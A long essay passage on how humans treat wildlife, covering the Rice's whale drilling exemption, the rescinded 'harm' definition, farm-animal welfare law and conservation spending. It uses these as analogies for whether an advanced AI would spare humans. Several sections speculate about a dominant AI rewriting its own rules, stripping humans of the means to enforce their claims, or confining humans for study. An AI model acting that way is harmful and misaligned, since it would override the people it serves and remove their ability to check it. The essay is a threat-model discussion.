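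The committee must ordinarily weigh alternatives and benefits before granting an exemption. Under Section 7(j) of the Act, however, it "shall grant" one if the Secretary of Defense finds it necessary for national security. The six officials voted unanimously, but this wording left them no real choice. In their order, published in the Federal Register's *Endangered Species Committee* (2026), they concluded that the usual tests and application process did not apply. The law also provides for a member from each affected state, though no state representative signed the order.

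The animal most at risk is the Rice's whale, which lives only in the Gulf. The government's latest estimate, from 2022, is that 51 remain. Ships can strike and kill them, and noise from the seismic air guns used to search for oil under the seabed can disrupt their navigation and communication. The Deepwater Horizon oil spill killed about 17% of the population, according to a federal study cited by Nilsen (2026) in *Trump’s ‘God Squad’ chose oil drilling over endangered species in the Gulf*. KIOS reported a decline of up to 22%. Scientists have warned that losing even one more whale could push the species towards extinction.

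In 2025 the National Marine Fisheries Service found that Gulf drilling could jeopardise the whale's survival unless companies took precautions, and it set out measures to prevent ship strikes. The exemption frees federal agencies from the duty to avoid jeopardising protected species and lifts the ban on take for the activities it covers. Patrick Parenteau, a law professor who helped write the original exemption clause, told Nilsen that the committee "literally has the power of life or death".

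Hegseth based his case on lawsuits by environmental groups, which sought slower ships and quieter exploration in the Gulf of Mexico. He argued that a defeat in court might halt oil production there and benefit America's adversaries. The Gulf produces almost 15% of American crude, and the United States was at war with Iran, which had closed the Strait of Hormuz to much of the world's oil.

He had some grounds for concern. In August 2024 a federal court in Maryland had struck down an earlier biological opinion, and companies warned that a gap before the next one could stop or seriously slow all drilling in the Gulf. But the court delayed its ruling's effect until the Fisheries Service had a replacement ready, so there was no gap, as the Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee (“God Squad”) Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026) recounts. The courts had already shown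 that they could enforce the Act without shutting down the industry.

The companies do not seem to have asked for the exemption, as Andrew Mergen and Erika Kranz, two environmental lawyers at Harvard, pointed out in Notice & Comment's *An Endangered Species Act Exemption Reveals Distrust of Process, Congress, and Courts* (2026). They also noted that the industry's main lobby group gave it only tepid support. Earthjustice's *‘Extinction Committee’ Allows Oil Drillers to Ignore Species Protections* added that the government had never denied a Gulf drilling permit because of the Act, though Earthjustice had an interest in saying so because it was about to sue over the decision. Some companies had, however, found the whale measures onerous, and trade groups welcomed an end to what they saw as endless lawsuits.

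So the government gave up protecting the Rice's whale mainly to remove a risk of future costs. This matters for the argument that an AI would spare humans because doing so would take few of its resources. Protecting the whale also cost little, but it gave the whale's defenders a right to go to court, which the government treated as a threat to something it cared about more. An AI that could easily leave humans a share might still object to their having any means of enforcing their claim to it.

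How much protection the whales still have is unclear. The committee's order requires protective measures to continue where they were already part of the government's drilling programme. The Congressional Research Service takes this to mean the measures that the drilling agencies imposed before consulting the biologists, which would exclude any the biologists added. E&E News' *What God Squad exemption* reported in April that federal officials insisted the animals would still be protected, while some environmentalists did not know which rules still applied.

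A second law also protects the whales. The Marine Mammal Protection Act still covers oil companies in the Gulf and has no committee that can waive it wholesale, as Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' briefings, pointed out. Overlapping protections are worth more than many separate parks under one authority, because someone has to remove each protection by a different route. The Gulf's sea turtles lack this second protection because they are not mammals.

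The exemption covers every existing lease and any new one the government issues up to 2029. The biologists expected a lease to run for as long as 40 years, so some of the exempted drilling could continue into the late 2060s, long after the war that justified the exemption.

### The challenges in court

Environmental groups tried and failed to stop the committee from meeting. They were already suing in the Maryland court, arguing that the 2025 biological opinion did too little to protect the whales. In late June 2026 Judge Deborah Boardman dismissed that case as moot because, under the exemption, the Act no longer applied to the drilling. Farah (2026), in *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis*, reported that the groups would keep fighting the exemption itself in Washington, DC.

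The challengers also lost in the federal district court in Washington, which dismissed three challenges within eight days in November 2026, as RTTNews' *Court Dismisses More Challenges To Security Exemption For Oil Drilling* (2026) reported. The court held that Congress had reserved such cases for the federal appeals courts, so it did not decide whether the exemption was lawful.

On 1 December 2026 the exemption was still in force and the groups had 60 days to appeal, according to the law firm Nossaman's *God Squad Litigation Update* (2026). One case, brought by oil and gas interests, remained before an appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, with a hearing set for 6 January 2027. It concerns whether the committee can attach protective measures to an exemption at all, so it could leave the whales with less protection than the order gave them.

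No party in that case is there to represent the whales. The environmental groups had withdrawn their own petitions, and the court refused to let another group, the Center for Biological Diversity, join. That leaves only the government, which lifted the whales' main protection, to defend the remaining ones. It is defending its order, including the conditions, against companies that object to them.

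### The meaning of "harm"

Governments can also weaken the Act by changing how its words are interpreted. Section 9 forbids people to "harm" endangered wildlife but does not define the term. For decades, the two wildlife services' regulations counted serious damage to habitat as harm if it actually killed or injured animals, for instance by leaving them nowhere to breed or feed. A landowner could therefore break the law by cutting down the trees that an endangered bird nested in.

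The services proposed deleting this definition in April 2025 and published the final rule on 14 July 2026, effective 14 September. They did not replace the definition, and the Fish and Wildlife Service explained in an internal memo that "take" now means only an act "intentionally and purposefully directed at a particular animal", according to Mondaq's *Recent Endangered Species Act Rule Deletes Regulatory Definitions Of “Harm”* (2026).

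The new reading comes from Justice Antonin Scalia's dissent in a 1995 Supreme Court case. The Court upheld the old definition six to three, partly because courts then deferred to an agency's reading of an unclear law. Scalia argued that the other words in the list, such as "hunt" and "shoot", describe things people do to animals on purpose. The Court ended that kind of deference in 2024, and the services now argue that Scalia's reading was the better one.

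The rule leaves state laws and Section 7 in place, so federal agencies must still avoid jeopardising species and ruining critical habitat. The services will not reopen existing permits just because of the change, according to the National Law Review's *FWS and NMFS Finalize Rescission of ESA “Harm” Definition*. The change matters most on private land where no federal permit is involved, because Section 9 was the main protection there. Several lawsuits are challenging the rule, including one by 21 state attorneys general. Judges have blocked similar changes before. The day before the Gulf vote, a federal judge struck down attempts from Trump's first term to weaken the Act's rules.

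This is the change to the Act most relevant to humans under advanced AI. People who worry about AI mostly fear that people will die because machines put the land, water or energy humans need to some other use, not because the machines hate them. A ban on deliberately attacking humans would not prevent this, just as the present reading of Section 9 does not stop a landowner from clearing a forest with endangered birds in it. A rule that protected humans would have to cover side effects, which are also the harms that take the most resources to avoid.

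### The price of an exemption

In the ordinary exemption process, the applicant has to explain why the project cannot change once the biologists have finished their opinion. Officials then have 20 days to check the application and 140 days to hold a formal hearing and write a report, and the committee has another 30 days to decide. The process is public and can take more than six months, and the applicant pays for the mitigation at the end. Hegseth's letter led to an exemption for a whole industry in 18 days.

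The quick route had been in the law for decades. In 2017 the Congressional Research Service noted that no Secretary of Defense had ever used it, and that the committee would have no discretion if one did. The wording of the Act didn't prevent its use, so earlier secretaries presumably had no wish to use it or expected it to hurt them politically. Now that one secretary has used it, doing so again may be easier. The Service has raised the possibility that officials could use the clause for oil drilling elsewhere, water supplies or fishing.

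People designing protections for humans should therefore pay as much attention to the exceptions as to the main rule. Even a law that forbids causing extinction, whatever the cost, gives little protection if it is easy to get around. Exceptions for emergencies and security are the most worrying, because a government or an AI with rivals can nearly always claim that its security is at stake.

The animals have no part in these decisions. Their interests count only when people take them up, and those people need a court that will hear them. The snail darter's defenders had one in 1978, but the Rice's whale's defenders had not found one by December 2026. Wildlife has never been able to punish a government for breaking its promises, so the consequences of granting an exemption depend entirely on how much trouble other humans are willing to cause.

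The division of power affects whether protections last. TVA could not finish its dam on its own authority because it answered to courts it didn't control, and Congress had to vote to get around them. If a single AI had taken over, nobody could stop it from changing its own rules. Several AI systems that checked one another might make a promise to humans harder to break. But shared power has also left the high seas almost unprotected. Humans would need AI systems that were separate enough to hold one another to a rule but could still act together to enforce it against outsiders. American wildlife has had something like this arrangement since 1973, but the snail darter still lost its river to the dam.

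## Animal welfare rules

Animal welfare rules spare individual animals some kinds of suffering while people go on using them. A slaughterhouse may kill a pig, for example, but has to stun it first. Endangered-species law, by contrast, protects the species and lets people kill individual animals by permit. Welfare rules are the better guide to what might happen to humans if an AI found them useful, because they cover animals that people have a use for, while conservation mostly concerns animals that are in people's way.

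People use animals in enormous numbers. The United States produced 822 million chickens for slaughter in a single month, according to official figures cited by Woodruff (2024), or nearly ten billion a year. Worldwide, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization counts more than 80 billion land animals slaughtered annually, most of them chickens. Researchers estimate that people also catch roughly one to two trillion wild fish a year, based on the weight of the catch divided by the weight of a typical fish.

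Lawmakers tend to start with a broad ban on cruelty and then add exclusions, which cover most of the animals that people use. New York passed the first state cruelty law in 1828, and every American state now has one, according to the National Agricultural Library's *State and Local Animal Welfare Laws*.

### Who counts as an animal

The main federal law is the Animal Welfare Act of 1966, whose stated aims at first covered only dogs and cats. Congress extended it in 1970 to other warm-blooded animals that people use in research, exhibit or keep as pets. But the definition of "animal" in the U.S. Code leaves out livestock and poultry raised for food or fibre, as well as birds, rats and mice bred for research.

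The Act's definition of "animal" depends on what people want the animal for. It can include a pig in a medical experiment, but it excludes a pig on a farm and a pig in an experiment on how to fatten pigs more efficiently, though all three can presumably suffer to the same degree.

Laboratories use rats and mice more than any other animals. The Department of Agriculture first used its discretion under the Act to exclude them by regulation, according to a 1999 notice in the Federal Register. A foundation that promotes alternatives to animal testing challenged the exclusion, and the department settled by agreeing to start writing rules that would cover rats and mice. A research lobby group tried to have the settlement thrown out and failed in September 2001, according to a timeline in Leary (2017), *Who Says Rats and Mice Are Not “Animals”?*, a magazine article for an anti-vivisection society.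 Eight months later, Congress wrote the exclusion into the Act.

Congress did so in a farm bill, the package that renews American agricultural policy every few years. The same bill ordered a study of how many rats, mice and birds laboratories were using and what it would cost to protect them, so Congress decided before it had the figures. As with the Tellico Dam, a clause in an unrelated bill undid a win for the animals' defenders.

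### Slaughter and customary practice

The Humane Methods of Slaughter Act of 1958 requires slaughterhouses to make livestock "insensible to pain", by a blow, gunshot, electricity, gas or some other quick method, before hanging them up or cutting them. It exempts religious slaughter. Since 1978, government inspectors have been able to stop a line where workers are handling animals inhumanely, and the standard also applies to imported meat. The Act protects all livestock except poultry, according to the National Agricultural Library's *Humane Methods of Slaughter Act*.

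That exception excludes most farm animals. Poultry made up an estimated 95% of the more than seven billion farm animals Americans slaughtered each year in the mid-1990s, as the lawyer David Wolfson noted in *Beyond the Law* (1996), an article on American cruelty law.

Birds get some protection from food-safety law. The Food Safety and Inspection Service's *Treatment of Live Poultry Before Slaughter* (2005) tells slaughterhouses to follow "good commercial practices" and to make sure birds have stopped breathing before they enter the scalding tank, so that they don't drown. The legal basis is the quality of the meat. Inspectors condemn the carcass of a bird that died before slaughter and may condemn a bruised one, and the document points out that condemned birds earn the company nothing. By this reasoning, a slaughterhouse has no cause to avoid rough handling that doesn't spoil the meat.

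Sources disagree about how much the notice protects birds. The National Agricultural Library treats it as a statement that existing law already ensures humane slaughter. The Animal Welfare Institute (2023), a campaign group, says the notice is not binding and notes that officials wrote that companies "should" treat birds humanely, rather than "must". The officials acknowledged that no federal statute specifically covered the humane slaughter of poultry, and gave this as their reason for refusing a 1995 petition to set humane standards for it.

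No federal law governs how most farm animals live before slaughter, so regulation is left to the states. Some state codes exclude certain animals from their definition of "animal", as Iowa's does with livestock and Delaware's with fish. Far more states exempt customary farming practices. Wolfson counted 28 states with such an exemption, 17 of which had added it in the previous ten years. The Animal Welfare Institute later counted 37. Its examples of exempt practices include castration and tail docking (cutting off part of an animal's tail).

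In these states, a practice becomes lawful once it is common. A single farmer who invented a painful procedure might be guilty of cruelty, but if the whole industry adopted it, the exemption would cover everyone. The Animal Legal Defense Fund's *Customary Cruelty in the Farm Industry* describes this as letting the industry police itself. According to the Animal Welfare Institute, the conduct that remains illegal is mostly conduct no responsible farmer would defend, such as stabbing animals with pitchforks to make them move.

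Wolfson inferred from the wave of amendments that ordinary farming might have been illegal without them. That may be too strong, since an industry might want an exemption to avoid being prosecuted, even if it expected to win. But the timing fits poorly with the view that protections grow steadily once people accept the principle. American states had banned cruelty for well over a century before most of them decided that the ban should not cover farmed animals, the largest group of animals that people keep.

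### Hens in Europe

European governments went further, agreeing in 1999 to ban barren battery cages, which are wire cages with nothing in them. The ban took full effect in 2012. The legal minimum had been 550 square centimetres per hen, somewhat less than a sheet of A4 paper. Farmers could still use "enriched" cages, which give each hen at least 750 square centimetres, slightly more than an A4 sheet, along with a nest, a perch and some litter to scratch in. The ban was one of the strictest welfare rules anywhere, but a hen in an enriched cage still can't fly or walk more than a few steps.

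Egg producers have since been moving hens out of cages altogether. Around half of the EU's laying hens were in enriched cages at the end of the 2010s. By 2025 the share had fallen to 34.5%, or 135.2 million birds, according to FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages*. Some countries passed bans, and many food companies promised to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Food Ingredients First's *EU Livestock Strategy revives cage-free farming push as Brussels targets protein security* reported that companies tracked by the campaign group Compassion in World Farming were on average 79% of the way to meeting their pledges, up from 64%. That average is little evidence about hens whose eggs go to companies that never made a pledge.

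The promised EU-wide ban has been much slower. About 1.4 million people signed the End the Cage Age petition, and on 30 June 2021 the European Commission, which drafts EU law, committed to proposing legislation by the end of 2023. It missed the deadline, and the petition's organisers took it to the EU's Court of Justice, which heard the case in March 2026 (The Brussels Times' *Uncage EU legislation*). In July 2026 the Commission said it would propose legislation for hens and meat chickens by the end of the year and for pigs in 2027.

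A draft of the poultry proposal leaked in November, ahead of its planned publication on 9 December. New or refurbished egg farms would have to be cage-free within a year of the law taking effect, but existing ones would get twelve years. If the law took effect in 2028, existing farms could keep hens in cages until 2040, almost two decades after the Commission accepted the petition. Farmers usually slaughter laying hens before they are two years old, so that delay would span perhaps ten generations of hens.

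This delay looks strange given how little the changes would cost. FarmingUK reported the Commission's provisional estimate that they would add about 0.3 euro cents to the cost of producing an egg and about half a percent to the price in shops. About a third of the extra cost comes from a separate measure, which would stop hatcheries killing some 330 million male chicks a year because they can't lay eggs. That leaves 0.2 cents an egg for getting rid of cages. A hen lays roughly 300 eggs a year, so letting her out would cost about 60 cents a year. If the Commission averaged the cost over all eggs, including those from hens already outside cages, the cost per caged hen would be closer to three times that, but still less than two euros.

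For this money, a hen could spread her wings, perch properly and lay in a nest, according to *The EU's Livestock Strategy*, an article in The Brussels Times that argues the campaigners' side. She might not be healthier, because hens in large flocks can peck one another to death, and how well a cage-free barn works depends a good deal on the farmer. She would still go to slaughter once her laying declined.

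Farmers object less to the cost per egg than to the prospect that foreign competitors won't have to pay it. Food Tank's *European Commission Commits to Phasing Out Caged Farming* (2022) reports that when the Commission made its promise, Pekka Pesonen of COPA-COGECA, which represents European farmers, asked how it would avoid "double standards" for imports. An egg farmer whose costs rise while a foreign competitor's do not may lose business, even if shoppers would hardly notice the difference in price. The leaked draft tries to address this by holding imported poultry products to comparable standards.

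Other animals have gained less. Almost all breeding sows in the EU are still kept in cages, according to The Brussels Times' *End of Cage Age*, although Sweden has restricted the practice. A cage ban would do little for meat chickens, because their main problems are crowding and breeds that grow too fast, according to Spanish campaigners quoted in Agroinformacion's *Se filtra la propuesta para prohibir las jaulas para gallinas*. Fixing either problem would require more barn space or more feed per kilogram of meat, so it would probably cost more than removing cages. The campaigners feared that the draft proposal would delay these changes.

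### California's pork

California's Proposition 12, which voters approved in 2018 with 63% in favour, is probably the strictest farm-animal law in the United States. It bans the sale of eggs, pork and veal from animals that were too confined to lie down, turn around or stretch their limbs, and it requires 24 square feet for each breeding pig. Many American sows spend their pregnancies in metal crates too narrow to turn around in, whereas a sow kept to the law's standard can walk about a pen.

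The law applies to all pork sold in California, wherever the pig lived. Nearly all of that pork comes from outside the state, so the law mostly affects farms elsewhere. Pork producers sued, arguing that California was in effect regulating farms in Iowa and that the Constitution leaves trade between states to Congress. The Supreme Court upheld the law by five votes to four in 2023. But the ruling left Congress free to override the law, and the industry then asked it to do so.

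Senator Roger Marshall and Representative Ashley Hinson introduced a bill to do so the same year, but it stalled. In July 2025 Hinson revived the idea as the Save Our Bacon Act, which would stop states from setting housing standards for livestock raised outside their borders, according to Straight Arrow News' *The $30M fight over pigs, pork and state power*. It would also undo a similar Massachusetts law that had passed with nearly 80% of the vote. The House included the measure in its farm bill, which it passed 224 to 200 in April 2026.

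The Senate has been less willing. A farm bill needs 60 votes there, and John Boozman, the Republican who chairs the agriculture committee, said he didn't believe any Democrat would vote for one that included the override. Marshall withdrew his sponsorship in June. The committee approved a version without the override in September, though senators could still add it on the floor (Vet Times, *Farm Bill advances without controversial act amid welfare row*, 2026). President Trump pressed Republicans to pass a bill before Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027. They had not done so by 4 December, and livestock rules were among the points still in dispute (Wyant, *Clock is ticking on Farm Bill 2.0*, 2026).

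The two sides disagree about what Proposition 12 has cost. The National Pork Producers Council, the industry's lobby, cites a North Dakota State University study that found prices of the affected products rose nearly 20% in California. Critics call this overstated and point to government data showing that about 27% of producers already comply without major disruption. Both figures can be true, because many farmers could comply while shoppers still paid more. Pork is a harder test of people's concern than eggs, because even half that price rise would be many times what the Commission expects from its cage ban, and Californians have tolerated it.

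Veterinary bodies have taken the producers' side. The American Veterinary Medical Association wrote to Congress that the law's requirements are "not scientifically based" and limit vets' freedom to choose the best housing for particular animals. The association has a fair point that floor area isn't the same as welfare. But the Animal Welfare Institute found no sign that the association had consulted its members, and found the letter online only on the pork lobby's website.

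Some of the law's most useful defenders are pig farmers. Joe Maxwell, a Missouri hog farmer and former lieutenant governor of the state, gets about 5% more for the pigs he sells in California. "If the wrong bill passes, I could lose my market," he told Moynihan (2026), in an article with that title. Dozens of Democratic senators also argued in a 2025 letter that an override would punish farmers who had spent money to comply (The New Lede, *Controversial Farm Bill measure targeting state animal laws heads to Senate showdown*). The Rice's whale had no such allies, because nobody in the Gulf had built a business on the rules that protected it.

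### Useful animals and ignored ones

On a pessimistic reading of this record, humans protect the animals they use only as far as protection is cheap. The Animal Welfare Act covers dogs but not mice, which laboratories need in large numbers. Cattle must be stunned before slaughter but chickens need not be, and it is hard to see how a difference in their capacity for pain could justify that. Europe may take until 2040 to protect hens, even at a cost of 60 cents a year for each hen.

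On this reading, it is worse for an animal to be useful to humans than to be ignored by them. No welfare law protects a sparrow on a chicken farm, but the sparrow has not been bred, as many chickens have, to grow too heavy for its legs. The comparison has limits, since most wild birds die young of hunger, cold or predators, and some may well have worse lives than a hen in a good barn. Still, the suffering that humans deliberately build into animals' lives falls almost entirely on the animals they use. These include livestock, which now far outweigh wild mammals in total mass, so a large and secure population is very little evidence of how well its members live.

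This would be bad for humans whom an AI found useful. Advanced AI would hardly need people's labour, but it might want to study them, as Musk hopes. The laboratory mouse is the animal that humans study most, and Congress has specifically excluded it from protection. An AI that was curious about people might keep many of them alive in conditions they would hate, and it would be most tempted to drop a welfare rule that interfered with an experiment.

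Animal welfare rules apply only to animals under someone's control, so similar rules would not protect humans an AI had no use for. Those humans would depend on the kind of protection that parks and endangered-species laws give wildlife. They could still die from lack of land and energy, but the AI would have no reason to confine or breed them.

Animal welfare rules have tightened even though hens and sows can't vote, strike or sue, which gives some grounds for hope. Millions of people who eat eggs and pork voted for rules that make them more expensive, and those rules have so far survived the Supreme Court and three years of attempts in Congress to overturn them. If concern for the powerless can grow in a species that profits from using them, it might also grow in an AI or among the people who direct one. Useful humans could then hope for better treatment over time. Unneeded humans might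 be easier to protect, since no industry would depend on their suffering, though somebody would still have to give up the use of their land.

This reading seems right about the direction of change in Europe and California, but that direction depended on who made the decision. Most Californians don't raise pigs. They could outvote the farmers who do, and each of them paid only a little more for bacon. Standards written by the people who use the animals, such as customary farming practice, have hardly restrained them. A single AI that had taken over would both use humans and set the rules for their treatment. Dividing power among several AIs would help useful humans only if some of the AIs had no stake in using people and could overrule those that did.

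Even the successful reforms are modest. Proposition 12 requires that sows have room to turn around, and the European ban would let hens live in barns. Both still allow people to keep and kill the animals. An AI that gave useful humans protections like those in Proposition 12 would make them somewhat more comfortable but no freer.

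## How much humans give wildlife, and why

Parks, endangered-species laws and welfare rules all require humans to give something up, but estimates of the total vary widely with the measure used. Humans spend about 0.2% of what they produce on nature and leave other species about 75% of the world's plant growth. Wild mammals make up about 5% of all mammals by weight.

### Money for nature and against it

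The United Nations Environment Programme's *State of Finance for Nature 2026* estimates that governments, companies and charities spent $220 billion in 2023 on "nature-based solutions", meaning work that protects, restores or manages nature while also benefiting people. That was 5% more than in 2022. Governments paid about 90% of the total.

In the same year, $7.3 trillion went into activities that directly damage nature, over thirty times as much. About $2.4 trillion of this was government subsidies, mostly for fossil fuels, farming and water use. The other $4.9 trillion was private finance for industries such as power, oil and mining.

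The comparison is crude. UNEP counted private finance as harmful if it went to a line of business that typically puts heavy pressure on nature, even if the individual company limited its damage. But it left out damage in companies' supply chains, so it probably understated the harm from food production. The overcounting doesn't seem large enough to close a gap of thirty to one.

Hardly any of this money is meant to hurt animals. When energy prices jumped after Russia invaded Ukraine, governments nearly doubled their fossil-fuel subsidies in a year to protect households and industry. People can sincerely pay for conservation and still do far more damage while pursuing other goals.

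### One part in a million

People who hope for a small kindness from an AI sometimes imagine it spending a millionth of its resources on humans. We can also measure human spending on nature as a share of our resources.

UNEP estimates that the world needs to spend $571 billion a year by 2030, which it equates to 0.5% of world output. That implies an output of about $114 trillion, of which $220 billion is about 1,900 parts in a million. Because the 0.5% is rounded, the true share could be anywhere from about 1,700 to 2,100 parts in a million. One part in a million would be only about $114 million.

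Much of the $220 billion pays for things people want for themselves. About $66 billion supports more sustainable farming, forestry and fishing, and another $42 billion goes to wastewater, pollution and environmental policy. Subtracting these amounts, along with private finance and foreign aid, leaves $82 billion that governments spend at home on protecting biodiversity and landscapes, or about 720 parts in a million.

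Some of that $82 billion also serves people, since parks attract tourists and forests keep drinking water clean. Nobody knows how much governments would spend if people didn't benefit. But even if 99% of the money were for people, the remaining 1% would come to seven parts in a million.

Spending on particular species gives a separate check. In *Noah's Ark in a Warming World*, Moore, Stokes and colleagues compiled American federal and state spending on individual endangered species from 1993 to 2016, which totaled roughly $25 billion. About $10 billion of that went to salmon and steelhead trout, which people catch for sport and for sale. The rest is more than $600 million a year from one country, or over five parts in a million of the world's output today.

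Charitable gifts are much smaller. Foundations gave $271 million to nature-based solutions in 2023. Just over half of that, or a little over one millionth of world GDP, went to protecting biodiversity and the biosphere. Total private giving is probably higher, because UNEP leaves out spending by environmental charities, partly to avoid double counting. Foundation giving is also an unreliable source of money, having fallen from $692 million in 2021.

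Humans therefore seem to pass the one-in-a-million test, probably by a wide margin. Governments have spent hundreds of parts in a million on conservation, but wild animals have kept losing habitat because the rest of the economy kept expanding into it. Likewise, we could learn little from an AI's budget for humans unless we also knew how the rest of its economy was affecting them.

Spending figures also leave out part of what humans give up. They include a warden's wages but not the crops or timber people could have taken from the land, which is the *opportunity cost* of leaving it alone. Moore and colleagues warn that for American endangered species this cost could be many times the direct spending, though nobody has added it up.

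### Plant growth and the weight of mammals

Nearly all land animals depend, directly or indirectly, on plant growth. Moore and colleagues cite an estimate that humans take 25% of the world's yearly plant growth, and 35% of its land, to support a few dozen species of crops and livestock. People leave most of the growth in a northern forest or a swamp because it isn't worth harvesting, so only a small part of the remaining 75% of plant growth is a reserve in the sense used here.

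The yearly figure also doesn't measure how much vegetation is left standing. *Circling the drain*, a paper on the extinction crisis, reports that the total mass of land plants has fallen by about half since farming began some 11,000 years ago. A wheat field may grow as much in a year as the woodland it replaced, but it has far fewer places for animals to live.

Wild mammals' share of the total weight of all mammals, including humans, has fallen from about half in the 1850s to about 5% now, as Nautilus (2025) reported. Greenspoon and colleagues (2025), in *The global biomass of mammals since 1850*, estimated that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly the same as humans and their domesticated mammals combined. Humans and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes. Wild mammals now weigh 60 million tonnes, according to the Weizmann Institute, where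 part of the team works.

Part of that fall only reflects the growth in people and livestock, which nearly tripled the total. Even if wild mammals had stayed at 200 million tonnes, their share would have dropped to about 15%. The rest of the fall happened because wild mammals lost 70% of their mass.

This is a problem for the fourth premise of the argument from conservation, that a small share of an enormous economy would be enough for humans. Wild mammals ended up with a small share of a larger total and were worse off, because people and cattle multiplied by taking over the land wild mammals lived on. A tiny fraction of an AI's output would help humans only if it included the things they need, such as farmland and a tolerable climate.

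Counting species misses most of this loss. About 2% of marine mammal species have gone extinct since the 1850s, but the total weight of marine mammals has fallen by about 70%, even after a moderate recovery in recent decades.

| Measure | Left to or spent on nature | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly plant growth that humans don't take | about 75% | Moore and colleagues |
| Wild mammals as a share of all mammals by weight | about 5% | Nautilus |
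| All finance for nature as a share of world output | about 0.19% | calculated from UNEP |
| Government spending at home on biodiversity and landscapes | about 0.07% | calculated from UNEP |
| Foundations' gifts for biodiversity | about 0.0001% | calculated from UNEP |

The biomass figures depend on which animals the researchers include. *Circling the drain* puts wildlife at 1% of vertebrate mass in 2015, but that estimate leaves out seals, sea lions, birds and amphibians. The top two rows describe what wild nature still has, for whatever reason, and the bottom three describe what people pay. Neither group isolates how much humans would otherwise take but choose to leave, which is what the argument about AI depends on.

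### Losses before conservation

Humans began killing off large animals long before anyone thought of conserving them. More than 178 species of large mammal disappeared in the Quaternary megafauna extinction, which was largely over by about 10,000 years ago (Ritchie 2021). Researchers still argue about how much a changing climate contributed. Yellowstone, usually considered the first national park, dates only from 1872.

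The timing of the mammoths' extinction helps the optimists, because the hunters had no idea that they were wiping out mammoths across whole continents. Their behavior is therefore poor evidence of what a stronger party does once it understands the consequences. On this view, the fair test is how humans have behaved since they learned that species can go extinct, and in that time they have at least tried to prevent it.

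But most of the loss in wild mammals' total weight is recent. Our World in Data estimates that land mammals weighed about 120 million tonnes 100,000 years ago and 90 million 10,000 years ago, so three quarters of the mass remained after most of the great extinctions. Since the 1850s, the weight of all wild mammals, on land and at sea, has fallen from 200 million to 60 million tonnes. Humans founded nearly all their parks during the same period.

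The prehistoric numbers are rough. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* points out that the researchers who produced them warned of large uncertainties, which journalists and campaigners then mostly ignored. The more recent decline is also uncertain, but it is so large that there would probably still be a decline even if the estimates were well off.

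The conservation record also includes only animals that survived long enough for someone to protect them. Giant ground sloths, for example, died out before anyone tried to conserve them. If an AI began to value humans only after an early period of careless growth, it might be too late to save them. People who began conserving wildlife late could still protect the species that remained, but humanity is a single species and might already be extinct.

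### Why people protect animals

Someone who protects something because it is useful to them has an *instrumental motive*, and someone who protects it for its own sake has an *intrinsic motive*. Bats eat insects that damage crops, so a farmer who cares nothing for bats may still want them around. Our World in Data counts wonder, awe, beauty and a moral duty not to cause extinction among the intrinsic motives.

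People who protect tigers for their beauty get something out of it, as do people who protect animals out of scientific interest or national pride. American agencies spent $354 million on the bald eagle, the country's emblem, between 1993 and 2016, and an equally endangered brown bird would probably have received less. Protection for these reasons depends on human tastes, which have nothing to do with what the animals want.

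Empathy and duty depend less on what the protector gets in return. Congress appealed to something like duty in 1973, when it protected obscure species along with famous ones. But the motives are usually mixed. Salmon matter to commercial fleets and weekend anglers, and have spiritual importance for the indigenous peoples of the Pacific Northwest, so no one can say which motive led to the $10 billion in spending.

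Economists try to measure the strength of these feelings by asking people what they would pay. In an analysis of 109 such estimates, the average household would pay $414, once, to protect a species, according to *The worth of wildlife*, a Pannell Discussions post by one of the researchers. Individual estimates ranged from $1 to $4,400, and people offered more for charismatic animals. For 36 American species, Moore and colleagues found that the amount the public said it would pay was typically ten to a hundred times what the government spent.

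These answers can't be taken literally. The United States has listed more than 1,600 species, and at $414 each a household would owe over $660,000. People who are asked about one animal are probably expressing their concern for wildlife in general, and they don't have to pay the amount they state. The amounts can also be negative when people would bear the cost themselves. In one survey, local residents' answers implied that they would pay to avoid a plan to help Steller sea lions that involved closing nearby fishing grounds.

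### Which animals people favour

Miralles, Raymond and Lecointre (2019), in *Empathy and compassion toward other species decrease with evolutionary divergence time*, tested whether people feel more for species that are closely related to them. They recruited 3,500 people online and showed each 22 pairs of photographs, drawn at random from 52 species that included mammals, insects, plants and fungi. Some participants chose the organism whose feelings they thought they understood better. Others chose which one they would save if both were in danger of death.

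For both empathy and rescue, people chose a species less often the longer ago its ancestors had split from ours, up to roughly 600 million years. Earlier splits made no further difference. People chose the highest-scoring species for empathy 91% of the time and the lowest-scoring one 12%. For rescue, the figures were 79% and 8%.

There were a few exceptions. People were keener to save an oak than its empathy score would predict, and much less keen to save a tick. They were also fairly willing to save a great white shark, so danger alone doesn't explain their reluctance to save the tick. The participants gave up nothing by making these choices, but the two sets of scores were closely correlated (0.87).

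Miralles and colleagues suggest that features animals share with us, such as a recognisable head, set off responses that evolved for dealing with other people. If so, human sympathy for animals comes partly from sympathy for other people. An AI with a similar sympathy might extend it to humans only if they resembled whatever it already cared about. This bias towards animals like us can change, though. Ragusa (2025), in *Why Humans Prefer Phylogenetically Closer Species*, notes that people often feel more compassion for octopuses and bees after learning how octopuses think and how bees cooperate.

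Governments show similar preferences in their spending. *Patterns of Behavior in Endangered Species Preservation* (Metrick and Weitzman, 1996) found that "visceral" characteristics, such as a species' size and whether people consider it a higher form of life, influenced spending much more than scientific ones, such as how endangered it is. Harvard Magazine's *The Noah's Ark Problem* (1999) illustrated this with the sand skink, a small Florida lizard without fur or feathers that had been losing its home to roads and buildings.

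The public has much the same preferences. Donald Coursey of the University of Chicago asked Americans how important it was to save each of 247 endangered or threatened animals. Bald eagles, whooping cranes and grizzly bears ranked highest, and rats, bats and beetles ranked near the bottom. High Country News reported that the government was spending nearly $5 million for every Florida panther it recovered, but little or nothing on the Tooth Cave spider.

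Moore and colleagues repeated the analysis of government decisions with 24 years of data and added plants and invertebrates. They found that the government heavily favored animals with backbones. If past patterns held, a newly listed bird would receive, in present value, about $108 million over the next century, a mammal $74 million, an invertebrate $8 million and a plant $3.5 million.

Within the vertebrates, the new results are less damning. Moore and colleagues found no clear favourites among mammals, birds, reptiles, amphibians and fish after allowing for other factors. A species' fame, measured by how often its name appears in books, made very little difference to its funding. More endangered species were much more likely to get legal protection. However, the statistical model of spending left out salmon for lack of data, and two kinds of fish, Chinook salmon and steelhead, received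 32% of all the money.

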